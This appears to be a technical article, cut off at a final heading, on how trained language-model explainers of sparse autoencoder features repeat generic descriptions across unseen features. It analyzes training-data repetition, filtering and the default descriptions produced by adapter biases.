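# Generic Descriptions Repeated Across Unseen Features in Automated Interpretability

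## Internal features, trained explainers and generic descriptions

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. Most of this work now concerns features, which are directions in the network's activations (the lists of numbers it computes for each token, or piece of text) that researchers treat as single units of meaning. A good description lets a reader predict when its feature will be active, but many descriptions are too broad for that.

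*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. The published description of one feature was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A language model wrote a text to fit it, a sentence about wrapping a button inside an HTML template, and the feature did not activate. A rival description named the Dart programming language, its core library and a file from Flutter, a toolkit for building apps in Dart. The text written from this description activated the feature at 135.54, well above its highest recorded activation of 80.589. The exact score deserves little weight, because the paper shows only one text per description and the Dart text is a single sentence packed with Dart terms. Still, the HTML sentence clearly fit the published description and did not activate the feature.

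The broad description comes from Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for exploring the internals of AI models. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a prompted model rather than a trained explainer, wrote it from example texts. The feature's page on Neuronpedia also has descriptions by Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and none of them mentions Dart. Two mention Swift, a different language, which suggests that the example texts contained Swift-like code and that the feature may respond to more than Dart. Yet "Dart" is among the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes in Gemma's output, so four prompted models missed something specific about this feature. There is much less evidence about whether trained explainers do the same, and whether they give many features the same vague description.

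### Features and decoder directions

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a language model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to untangle them. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the vector from those features. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, write the two steps as

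$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation vector, with $d$ entries. The encoder turns it into $\mathbf{z}$, which has one entry per feature and many more entries than $\mathbf{h}$. Training typically penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ and activity in $\mathbf{z}$, so that most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ end up at zero. In the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 entries are non-zero at a time.

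Written out, the second equation is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_i z_i \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. This column is the feature's decoder direction. The weight $z_i$ changes from token to token, while $\mathbf{v}_i$ stays fixed once training ends. Anyone who wants to know what the feature means can therefore look at the texts on which $z_i$ is large, or at the vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ itself.

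### From activating texts to trained explainers

Most published descriptions are based on the texts that activate a feature. The method dates from 2023, when OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2, and others later applied it to SAEs. Paulo and colleagues first record where each feature is active in 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they then give Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and the model writes a short description. Finally, a model uses the description to sort activating texts from others, and the description's score reflects how well the model does this.

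The choice of excerpts affects how broad a description is. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest activations, the descriptions tended to be concise and specific but missed the rest of the feature's range. Excerpts taken evenly from weak to strong could produce descriptions too broad to mean much. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that prompted models lean toward generic summaries anyway. The labeling prompt in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) includes an instruction against this, "Don't collapse to a generic label when a specific one is clearly supported".

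*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reports that modern SAEs have between $10^5$ and $10^7$ features per model, which is too many to label by hand. Automated labeling is still feasible, since Paulo and colleagues estimate that their setup costs $200 per million features, or about $2,000 for the largest of these dictionaries. Stronger models cost more. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes frontier-model descriptions as expensive and scoring them as more expensive still. Meng and colleagues stress a more persistent problem, which is that every new SAE requires another pass over the corpus, another search for excerpts and another round of summaries.

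A trained explainer avoids this. Its developers fine-tune a language model on pairs of feature vectors and existing descriptions, so that it produces the description when given the vector. Meng and colleagues, for instance, scale the decoder direction to the size of the model's activations at the last four tokens of a fixed prompt, add it to those activations, and train only the layers above that point. After training, the explainer needs only a new feature's vector and the short prompt to describe it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features. With 0.8 percent of the training data, it reached at least 71 percent of its final score on every measure they used. In principle, a laboratory could describe a small share of a dictionary the slow way and use the explainer for the rest.

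Lin and Chanin gave SAE vectors to a model that was trained to describe ordinary activations but not on any feature descriptions. The model produced passable descriptions of some features, but Lin and Chanin call the test "super unscientific" and warn that such models can confabulate.

The existing descriptions usually come from Neuronpedia. He et al., Li et al. and Meng et al. all use descriptions from it as training targets or as the standard of comparison. These descriptions are often poor. Meng et al. inspected 200 random features from one SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and for 155 of them the activating texts showed no coherent pattern. The Neuronpedia description was accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5 percent of the whole sample. Meng et al. filter their training pairs for this reason. Some features also lack the activating texts needed to check a description. *Follow the Features*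 (2026), a paper on selecting training data, lists its four most important features from the same family of SAEs, and Neuronpedia had no activating texts for three of them.

### Generating a description or retrieving one

A trained explainer is useful only if it works on unseen features, meaning features whose vectors and descriptions were not in its training data. To test this, Li and colleagues held out 1,550 features, He and colleagues 300 per layer, and Meng and colleagues up to 2,200 per SAE. All of them split the data by feature, so the same wording can appear in both the training and held-out sets. An explainer can therefore score well on an unseen feature by repeating a description that appeared many times in training.

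Given an unseen vector, a system can generate text word by word, as the explainers above do, or it can retrieve an entry from a description bank, a fixed list of candidates. Li and colleagues built a simple retriever as a baseline. It finds the training feature whose vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ has the largest inner product with the new vector $\mathbf{v}$, and reuses that feature's description $D$:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{NN}}(\mathbf{v}) = D\Big(\arg\max_{\mathbf{v}_i \in S_{\text{train}}} \langle \mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v} \rangle\Big).$$

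A judge model compared the outputs with the Neuronpedia descriptions and scored them out of 100. With Llama, the retriever averaged 58.5 and the generating explainer 76.2. With Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 32.4 and 43.5. The generating explainers had therefore learned to do more than look up a neighbor, although the retriever scored about three quarters as high as they did.

Retrieval can also compare a vector directly with text. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a learned linear map to translate an image classifier's features into the vector space that the CLIP model uses for both images and text. The method then picks the candidate descriptions with the highest cosine similarity to the feature. It creates a new list of candidates for each image, whereas a description bank stays the same for every feature. A fixed bank forces some repetition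 when features outnumber entries. With 1,000 entries and 100,000 features, each entry has to describe 100 features on average.

### The comparison with zero-shot learning

Machine-learning researchers have long studied a related problem called zero-shot learning, in which a system must assign labels that had no examples in its training data. A classifier that has seen pictures of horses and tigers but never of zebras can still choose "zebra" if it also has a written description of each animal or a list of its attributes, such as stripes and hooves. It learns to match pictures to these descriptions or attributes from the animals it has seen, and that mapping has to carry over to animals it hasn't seen.

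Describing unseen features resembles this in that a mapping from vectors to language must generalize beyond the pairs it was trained on. Retrieving descriptions from a bank resembles it more closely, at least when the bank includes descriptions that no training feature had. Li and colleagues' retriever doesn't meet that condition, because everything in its bank comes from the training set.

The likeness is weaker for text generators, because a generator has no fixed label set and can compose a description that nobody wrote. Meng and colleagues injected two decoder directions at once. Their explainer described one direction alone as love and enthusiasm, the other alone as coffee and its contexts, and the two together as "love of coffee". These are selected examples, but they show that combination is possible.

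The analogy is also limited because zero-shot classifiers and explainers differ in what counts as an error. If every test picture shows an animal absent from training, any label from the training set is wrong. But a description copied word for word from the training data may be right for an unseen feature, because SAE dictionaries contain many related features. Results on zero-shot classifiers can therefore suggest why an explainer might repeat descriptions, but only measurements on explainers can establish how often it does so wrongly.

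### What counts as collapse

A generic description is broad enough to fit many distinct features. Collapse means giving a few generic descriptions to many distinct features, beyond what the features' real overlap warrants. Two pairs of features in Llama-3.1-8B from He and colleagues show why overlap matters. The first pair have similar decoder directions, and both respond to forms of the verb "have", so nearly identical descriptions are fair. The second pair have decoder directions that are far apart. One concerns HTML and CSS styling and the other code for filling and migrating databases, yet their Neuronpedia descriptions, also written by prompted models, both open with "Technical terms related to".

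Collapse is a property of a set of outputs, so a single description can't reveal it. An explainer trained by He and colleagues, before its later preference training, described one feature as "HTML tags and their attributes". A model wrote ten texts from that description, and none activated the feature strongly enough to count. The final version of the explainer named superscript tags, and all ten texts written from its description activated the feature. The early description was too broad, but it would be a case of collapse only if the explainer had used the same words for many other features.

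Other faults look similar but need different remedies. A description can be specific and still wrong. For example, GPT-5 described another feature in Llama-3.1-8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but the feature responded to a sentence of film titles containing the word "Hates". A correct description can also be too generic, since "code" may be true of a hundred features and so doesn't distinguish them.

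Sometimes a description is vague because of the feature itself. Researchers call a feature with several unrelated meanings polysemantic, and *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) treats neglect of this as a separate fault from overly broad wording. McCann describes the two as mirror images, because a polysemantic feature has many meanings, while a generic description is shared by many features. The two problems can occur together. Meng and colleagues found no coherent pattern in the texts for most of the 200 features they inspected. For such a feature, a vague description may be the best available, and anyone who only counted vague descriptions would wrongly blame the explainer.

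Lastly, a language model can get stuck in a loop and repeat a word or phrase within one output. This text-generation failure shows up in a single description, whereas the descriptions in a collapse can each be fluent.

Three causes of collapse are plausible. The training descriptions may be repetitive, as McCann found even for descriptions written by human experts. A text generator may learn to give a default answer when the vector carries little information. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), small adapters did produce generic feature categories when given a vector of zeros. In retrieval, a few descriptions may become hubs, meaning that they are among the nearest neighbors of unusually many features.

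## Repeated and vague descriptions in the training data

A trained explainer learns to reproduce the descriptions in its training set, and it learns their repetitions along with everything else. Li and colleagues train their explainers on a standard loss, which in simplified form is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{v}}\big[\log p(D(\mathbf{v}) \mid \mathbf{v})\big].$$

Here $D(\mathbf{v})$ is the existing description of the feature with vector $\mathbf{v}$, and the loss is large when the explainer gives that description a low probability. Suppose 100 training features all have the description "plural nouns". The loss is lowest when the explainer produces this phrase for all 100, even if one feature responds to plurals in algebra and another to plurals in code. An explainer that fits its training set perfectly therefore repeats descriptions as often as the training set does, and it will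 probably reuse them for unseen features with similar vectors.

How much repetition an explainer learns depends on how repetitive its training descriptions are. Neither Li and colleagues nor Meng and colleagues report how many distinct descriptions their training sets contain, so the evidence comes from counts of distinct descriptions for other sets of features.

### Repetition in human descriptions

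The most detailed count is by McCann, who analyzed descriptions that Samuel Marks and colleagues wrote by hand for their Sparse Feature Circuits project. McCann reports only 235 distinct descriptions for 722 features, which come from Google's Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. Of these features, 593 (82.1 percent) have exactly the same description as at least one other. The most common description, "plural nouns", labels 101 features, and the eleven most common label 40.3 percent of the features.

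Each string labels 3.07 features on average, but this understates the repetition because a few large groups contain many of the features. The group sizes McCann lists imply that a randomly chosen feature shares its string with at least 20 others on average.

McCann also measures how far a description narrows down which feature it belongs to. Let $F$ be a feature picked at random from $N$ features, and let $A$ be its description. The descriptive resolution is

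$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a,$$

where $n_a$ is the number of features with description $a$. The first term is the number of bits needed to single out one feature, where each bit halves the number of candidates. The sum is the average number of bits still missing after someone has read the description. If every description is unique, the sum is zero and the resolution is at its maximum. If all features have the same description, the resolution is zero.

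For 722 features, the first term is $\log_2 722 = 9.50$ bits. A reader who sees "plural nouns" still has 101 candidates, which leaves $\log_2 101 = 6.66$ bits. Because 101 of the 722 features have this description, it contributes $(101/722) \times 6.66 = 0.93$ bits to the sum. The 129 strings that occur only once contribute nothing. Over all 235 strings the sum is 2.85 bits, so

$$I(F;A) = 9.50 - 2.85 = 6.65 \text{ bits},$$

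or 70 percent of the maximum. The missing 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven equally likely features, since $2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$. A single string, "plural nouns", accounts for about a third of them.

### How far the human figures carry

This corpus is unlikely to resemble a whole SAE dictionary. The 15 most common strings all concern grammatical number or the words "he" and "she", and together they label 326 features, or 45 percent of the corpus. The Sparse Feature Circuits project traces which features a model uses in particular tasks, and one of its main tasks is making a verb agree with its subject. If many of the annotated features came from that task, as seems likely, that would explain the surplus of plural nouns. McCann similarly attributes the difference in resolution between Gemma (61.8 percent of the maximum) and Pythia (80.9 percent) largely to the Gemma features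 being concentrated in one conceptual region.

Some of the repetition may also reflect real overlap between features. Of the 106 strings that occur more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. McCann correctly counts these as distinct features but concedes that a model may represent the same concept in several layers for a reason. Repetition across layers doesn't arise for Meng and colleagues, who train each explainer on the SAE of a single layer. Li and colleagues train on nearly all layers at once. When they gave their explainer a wrong layer number, 75.2 percent of the tokens in its descriptions stayed the same, so it makes little use of that number. Two features that represent the same thing in different layers may well need the same description anyway.

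The labels hide some differences between features, though. The annotators' notes on features labeled "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages, and the prediction of particular words such as "are" and "were". Only 70 of the 722 features have a note, but 39 of those notes use hedging words such as "mostly" or "except", so the annotators evidently knew that their short labels left things out. Training an explainer on the labels alone omits these qualifications.

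Exact matching undercounts repetition because it treats "promotes plural verbs" (18 features), "predicts plural verbs" (14) and "promotes plural verb forms" (9) as three unrelated descriptions. There is also a small discrepancy in the data. McCann gives 470 features for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, a total of 747. Removing the one duplicate that the paper mentions leaves 746, which is still 24 more than 722. This difference is too small to change the overall pattern.

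### Repetition in machine-written descriptions

McCann expects machine-written descriptions to repeat even more than the experts' descriptions. The experts had full activation data and plenty of time, whereas automated pipelines see fewer texts and often choose the description that best predicts a feature's activity, whether or not it also fits other features. McCann notes that this still needs to be measured. Machine-written descriptions could also repeat less, because someone who annotates the features of a circuit has good reason to give similar features the same name, while a language model that describes features one at a time has no record of its earlier descriptions and may word the same idea differently each time.

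The only available count of duplicate strings on Neuronpedia doesn't fit McCann's expectation. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up 140 features of Gemma 3 27B, all from one layer, whose activity differed between good and bad news summaries. Neuronpedia had descriptions for 113 of them, all written by the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 111 were distinct. Only "numbers and currency" and "three" appeared twice. McCann's formula gives a resolution of 6.78 out of a possible 6.82 bits, or 99.5 percent.

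However, a small sample makes duplicates look rare, since two features with the same description are unlikely to both be in it. A fairer comparison uses the chance that two features drawn at random from the sample share a string. This chance is about 1 in 35 in McCann's corpus and 2 in 6,328, or about 1 in 3,200, among the 113 Gemma features, so repetition is still far rarer in the Gemma sample. If that rate held across all of this SAE's roughly 16,000 features, each described feature would share its exact string with roughly four others. This estimate is unreliable because it rests on only two matches in a non-random sample, but those matches are compatible with substantial repetition across the full dictionary.

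Descriptions with different wording can also have nearly the same meaning. Exact matching would count "rating scales 1-10 or 1-5" and "numerical rating '3'" as separate descriptions. Of the 140 features, 36 had descriptions about numbers or quantities and 21 had descriptions about code or markup. The researchers recorded activations just before the model gave a numerical score, so it is not surprising that many features were about numbers.

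*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a test of whether such differences in wording reflect differences in how features respond. Five features in one SAE had descriptions that were broadly about coffee. Large SAEs often split one broad feature into several narrower ones, so the researchers expected the five to behave similarly but distinguishably. They chose groups of words to fit each description and measured how strongly every feature responded to every group. No feature responded markedly more to the words chosen for its own description. An exact-match count would have treated these descriptions as distinct, although they didn't help tell the features apart.

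Habits of wording probably contribute more to repetition than length does, though McCann also argues that short descriptions make repetition inevitable. The human labels average 2.98 words, and 73 percent have three words or fewer. But a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows a billion three-word sequences, and even if only a tiny fraction make sense, there are enough to describe every feature in any current dictionary differently. The Gemma descriptions are also mostly a few words long, and nearly all of them differ.

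### Vague and wrong reference descriptions

Ma and colleagues found that automatic descriptions of features tend to be too broad. The usual method makes this likely because a broad description fits the activating texts as well as a narrow one. To distinguish between the two, Ma and colleagues look for sentences that resemble the activating texts but don't activate the feature.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates the problem with a feature that responds to "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the available texts, the description will probably mention only "Tom". It then has high recall, since it covers every text that activates the feature, but low precision, since it also covers texts that don't. The researchers checked descriptions against regular expressions, which are exact patterns for matching text. About half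 of the features had essentially perfect descriptions, with a combined score for precision and recall (F1) of at least 99.5. The rest had descriptions that were too broad to varying degrees. Features that an exact pattern can capture are presumably among the easier ones to describe, so this result may overstate the accuracy of machine descriptions in general.

Broad descriptions still carry information. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), classifiers that read only Neuronpedia's descriptions sorted features into three categories (agency, event and world) more accurately than chance. But sorting features into three categories requires very little detail, and many generic descriptions would provide enough.

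Errors in the reference descriptions also make explainers look worse than they are. Li and colleagues manually checked what had gone wrong in 100 outputs that their judge model had scored zero against the Neuronpedia description.

| Cause of the zero score | Share |
|---|---|
| Noisy or incorrect reference description | 43.5% |
| Plain explainer error | 27% |
| Feature active too rarely to characterize | 18% |
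| Mistake by the judge model | 11% |

The text of the paper gives 27.7 percent for plain explainer error. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia description was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", which is generic and wrong. Although its training data included vague descriptions like this one, the explainer described the feature as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts".

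The sample provides little evidence about whether the explainer inherited vagueness from its training data, because the sample contains only cases where the explainer's description and the reference disagreed completely. If both descriptions had been "technical terms", the case would not have been included in the human check.

Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that explainers don't simply copy bad labels. They had a simulator, a model that reads a description and predicts where the feature will be active, and compared its predictions with the real activations. The Neuronpedia descriptions scored 43.3 out of 100, and the trained explainer's own descriptions scored 45.1. The gap is small, and the simulator had also learned from Neuronpedia descriptions, but the explainer did at least as well as the descriptions it was trained on. This is probably because isolated errors follow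 no pattern, so the explainer can't learn them from the vectors and they partly cancel out. But a stock phrase attached to hundreds of related features forms a regular pattern, which training reinforces.

### Filtering the training pairs

Developers can remove poor descriptions before training. The easiest way would be to use the scores that Neuronpedia already stores, but Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a flaw in one common type of score. To produce it, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description. In the stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, texts that didn't activate the feature had 3.6 marks on average, against 1.9 for texts that did. Chen wrote a rule that doesn't use the description and only compares the number of marks with the number used for non-activating texts. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969,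 while the language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. Chen found no sign that those models were counting marks, and the scores may still rank descriptions sensibly. But because a rule that doesn't use the description does better on these tests, a high score is weak evidence that the description is good.

Meng and colleagues built their own filter instead. For each feature they collected up to 12 distinct excerpts with strong activations, and marked the most active token and any others that reached 60 percent of its strength. A judge model, Qwen3-30B, then rated three things:

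- **Coherence:** whether the marked tokens play the same role across the excerpts, from 1 to 5.
- **Specificity:** whether the description gives one precise account of that role, from 1 to 5.
- **Support:** the share of excerpts that the description fits.

To pass the first stage, a pair needed at least 3 for both coherence and specificity, and 75 percent support. Under the instructions for this stage, the judge can give labels such as "sentence endings" at most 2 for specificity unless the marked tokens share a more concrete role that the description names. Pairs that passed went through a stricter check on up to eight excerpts, where training pairs needed at least 4 on both scales and 87.5 percent support (seven of eight excerpts). Meng and colleagues inspected 50 of the surviving pairs and found them generally sound.

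They don't state what share of pairs passed the filter, but their dataset sizes give a range. For each SAE, they set aside 2,200 qualifying features for testing and trained on 12,000, 24,000 or 48,000 pairs, whichever was the largest number the remaining features allowed. For layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B they used 12,000, so between 14,200 and 26,200 features must have qualified, or 5 to 10 percent of a dictionary of about 262,000. When they inspected the same SAE by hand, 11.5 percent of features passed, so the filter is about as strict as human inspection or slightly stricter. For layer 16 they had enough for 48,000 pairs, so at least 19 percent qualified. Discarding so many pairs does limited harm, since training on 1,500 gave most of the accuracy that training on 48,000 did.

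The filter has weaknesses with broad and repeated descriptions. The judge sees only texts that activate the feature, so it would miss the problem with "Tom" and "Hello" unless the wording itself looked vague. Qualifying pairs were also more common among low-index features, which these SAEs' training method is meant to make more general. The filtered set may therefore overrepresent broad features, for which broad descriptions are correct.

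The judge also evaluates only one feature at a time, which matters more for collapse. "Plural nouns" is coherent and fairly specific, so if it fit every excerpt for each of 100 features, all 100 pairs could pass and the explainer would still learn to use one phrase for all of them. It is also unknown whether filtering makes an explainer's own descriptions more specific, because Meng and colleagues varied the number of training pairs, the prompt and the way they injected the vector, but never trained on unfiltered pairs for comparison.

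## How a text-generating explainer falls back on a default description

A text-generating explainer's output can be more repetitive than the descriptions it was trained on. The explainer writes something for every vector, and when it can barely interpret one, it tends to write a description that suited many training features.

### From a vector to a description

Meng and colleagues give their explainer the same prompt for every feature. The prompt ends with "The target concept is:" and a few tokens that mark the start of the model's reply. They divide the decoder direction $\mathbf{v}$ by its length, which leaves a vector of length one, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$. The model processes the prompt up to a chosen layer, where they change the activation $\mathbf{h}_s$ at each of the last four tokens:

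$$\mathbf{h}'_s = \mathbf{h}_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}.$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the four activations before the change, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. At the default of $\alpha = 0.2$, the added vector is about a fifth as long as the activations. The remaining layers process the changed activations, and the model generates up to 15 tokens by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step.

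Other explainers inject the vector at a placeholder, a token that is in the prompt only to receive it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In these models, the vector is added to the placeholder's activation after the second layer, because replacing the activation made activations grow too large during training. Li and colleagues insert the vector before the first layer, as if it were the embedding of an ordinary token.

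In Meng and colleagues' design, the vector is the only input that differs between features. If it had no effect, greedy decoding would give every feature the same description.

Training uses the cross-entropy loss from the previous section. Written out for the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ of one description, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, \mathbf{v}).$$

The prompt's tokens don't count toward the loss. Each pair of vector and description contributes to it separately, so the loss never compares the descriptions of two features. It doesn't penalize an explainer for using one phrase a thousand times, as long as the phrase is likely enough each time.

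### Why the likeliest description can be generic

Cross-entropy is lowest when the explainer's probabilities match how often each description occurs among the features it can't tell apart. Suppose that an explainer can see from certain vectors that the features concern software, but nothing more. Suppose also that 20 percent of such features in the training set had the description "technical terms", while eight specific descriptions, such as "database queries", had 10 percent each. (These numbers are invented.) The best the explainer can do is to learn these probabilities:

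| Description | Probability |
|---|---|
| "technical terms" | 0.20 |
| each of eight specific descriptions | 0.10 |
| all eight specific descriptions together | 0.80 |

Suppose that, for one kind of feature, "technical terms" is the right description 20 percent of the time and each of eight specific descriptions is right 10 percent of the time. Given 100 unseen features of this kind, an explainer that always picks the most likely description will write "technical terms" 100 times, although only about 20 of the reference descriptions use that phrase. It uses the phrase five times as often as the training data does, even though nothing went wrong in training. Repeating any one of the specific descriptions instead would match the reference only about 10 times.

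Greedy decoding complicates this slightly because it compares tokens rather than whole descriptions. If three of the eight specific descriptions began with "references to", that opening would have a probability of 0.30, and the model would choose it over "technical". It would then finish the phrase with one of three equally likely endings. A stock opening can therefore have a high probability even when no complete description is common, and the ending may be a guess.

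This argument doesn't apply when the vector is easy to read. If the vector pointed clearly to database queries, the explainer might give that description a probability of 0.90, making the generic phrase much less likely. So the argument predicts default answers only for features that the explainer can't identify. We can't use it to predict how many such features there are.

### One vector for every feature

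The best evidence that explainers learn a default comes from *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, by Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues. They leave the language model unchanged and train only a small adapter, which transforms the decoder direction before it enters the model. The prompt asks for the meaning of a placeholder, and the transformed vector takes the placeholder's position. Their simplest useful adapter is

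$$f(\mathbf{v}) = a\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{b},$$

where $a$ is a single number and the bias $\mathbf{b}$ is a vector that is the same for every feature. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose activations have 4,096 entries, this adapter has only 4,097 trainable numbers.

Pepper and colleagues trained several adapters on features from two SAEs for the model's layer 19 and measured the average loss per token on held-out features:

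| Adapter | Trainable numbers | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.834 |
| Scaling only | 1 | 4.543 |
| Scaling and bias | 4,097 | 1.787 |
| Scaling, bias and a low-rank matrix (rank 64) | 528,000 | 1.619 |
| Full matrix and bias | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

The best adapter lowered the loss by 3.215, and adding the bias accounts for 2.756 of that, or about 85 percent. If the losses are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token was about 1 in 94 with scaling only, 1 in 6 with the bias and 1 in 5 with the best adapter. On a small SAE for Gemma-2-9B, the bias accounts for almost all of the gain. Scaling lowered the loss from 5.382 to 5.377, adding the bias lowered it to 1.960, and no larger adapter did better.

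These figures don't show that the explainer mostly ignores its input, even though the bias contains no information about any particular feature. One reason is that much of the loss has little to do with meaning. Without training, Llama answers the prompt like a dictionary, with long definitions and alternatives. The training descriptions are short phrases that all end with the same closing quotation mark and end-of-turn marker. A bias that only made the model write a short phrase in the right style and stop would improve the predictions for every feature.

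The 85 percent is also not the share that the bias would achieve alone. Both the scaling-only run and the run with the bias included the decoder direction, so the drop from 4.543 to 1.787 could come partly from the bias making that direction readable. Testing this would take a run with the bias but no decoder direction, or with directions shuffled among features, and Pepper and colleagues report no loss for either.

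A large contribution from the bias is compatible with highly specific descriptions. The clearest example is in the same paper, where Pepper and colleagues also trained adapters on vectors for about 50,000 Wikipedia topics. The bias accounts for 80 percent of the best adapter's gain on these topics, yet descriptions from the adapter with only scaling and a bias retrieved the correct topic in first place 79.4 percent of the time. This would be impossible if that adapter gave most topics the same description.

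### What the bias produces alone

Pepper and colleagues ran a control that shows the default directly, though in the generated text and not in the loss. They gave the adapters a vector of zeros, so that $f(\mathbf{0}) = \mathbf{b}$, and let the model write a description from the bias alone. The adapter trained on the SAE features in the table above produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics". Another, trained on features from an SAE by the company Goodfire, produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". When they sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one, the first adapter gave other broad categories, such as "numerical values and measurements".

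The adapters trained on Wikipedia topics gave more specific defaults. Given the zero vector, the Llama adapter produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin", and the adapter for the larger of two Qwen models described a 1976 outbreak of Ebola. Pepper and colleagues had Claude write the Wikipedia descriptions and instructed it to make each one identify its topic uniquely. A default therefore resembles a typical training description, and is vague when those descriptions are vague. An explainer trained on unique descriptions could still give one default to many features, but its errors would be specific and easier to notice.

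Real features have nonzero vectors, so it matters how quickly the default description's influence fades as the vector gets stronger. Pepper and colleagues tested this by converting all the Goodfire descriptions to capital letters and training a new adapter on them. Capitals carry no meaning, so they serve as a marker of the bias's influence. At test time, they multiplied the vector by various scales before it entered the adapter, leaving the bias unchanged. They measured the results for 1,000 features at each scale. The hit rate is the share of texts written from a description that activate the feature. The last column tracks a single feature across the scales.

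| Scale | In capitals | Hit rate | Description of one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% | "THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO USE A NEW CONCEPT OR FEATURE" |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% | "THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO HANDLE OR PROCESS INPUT" |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% | "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING" |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% | "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING" |
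| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% | "A FUNCTION THAT WILL BE CALLED WHEN SOMETHING HAPPENS" |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% | "on" or "at" in English |

At the lowest scale, the description is close to the Goodfire default and nearly useless for this feature. At 1.3, it is specific but still in capitals, so the bias can control the style while the vector supplies the content. At 5.5, the vector overwhelms the bias, and the model reverts to dictionary definitions, in this case of a preposition. With the best scale chosen for each feature, the adapter trained on capitals had a hit rate of 60.7 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for an ordinary adapter.

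This is good evidence that the bias sets the output format and also supplies a generic answer when the vector is weak. Some such fallback is mathematically unavoidable, because $a s\hat{\mathbf{v}} + \mathbf{b}$ approaches $\mathbf{b}$ for every feature as the scale $s$ approaches zero. The vector strength needed to avoid it has to be measured for each feature, and the hit rates suggest it varies a great deal.

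Examples from Llama-3.3-70B show several features receiving similar broad descriptions. Pepper and colleagues generated six descriptions per feature at different scales and looked for features where two ways of scoring descriptions disagreed most about which was best. Three of the ten features they list got the following pairs:

| Broad description | Specific description of the same feature |
|---|---|
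| "Technical explanations of how software systems work" | embedded or operating systems |
| "Technical code documentation and explanatory text" | a CMake variable holding the path to a library |
| "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" | the release history of Windows |

The descriptions in the left-hand column are so similar that they barely distinguish the three features. Every text written from the specific descriptions activated the feature, and none written from the broad ones did. The broad description came from the lower scale for the first two features, as the default-answer argument predicts, but from the higher scale for the Windows feature. For each of two adapters, the lower scale gave the broader type of description in 17 of the 20 most extreme cases. The researchers picked these features for their extreme disagreement, so the examples can't show how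 common the pattern is, but they do show that an explainer can write a vague description of a feature it can also describe precisely.

However, an adapter doesn't fall back on a phrase repeated in its training data when the vector is clear. The event-handling feature in the table of scales has a reference description that 51 features share, "The assistant should complete a code snippet". Only 2 percent of the texts written from this phrase activated the feature. An ordinary adapter, which never saw this feature in training, described it as event listeners and callback functions, and all the texts written from that description activated it. Pepper and colleagues say they picked this case by hand. Improvements as extreme occurred for 30 of 4,541 held-out Goodfire features and 87 of 3,243 from the other SAEs.

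### Why the full-matrix adapter overfits

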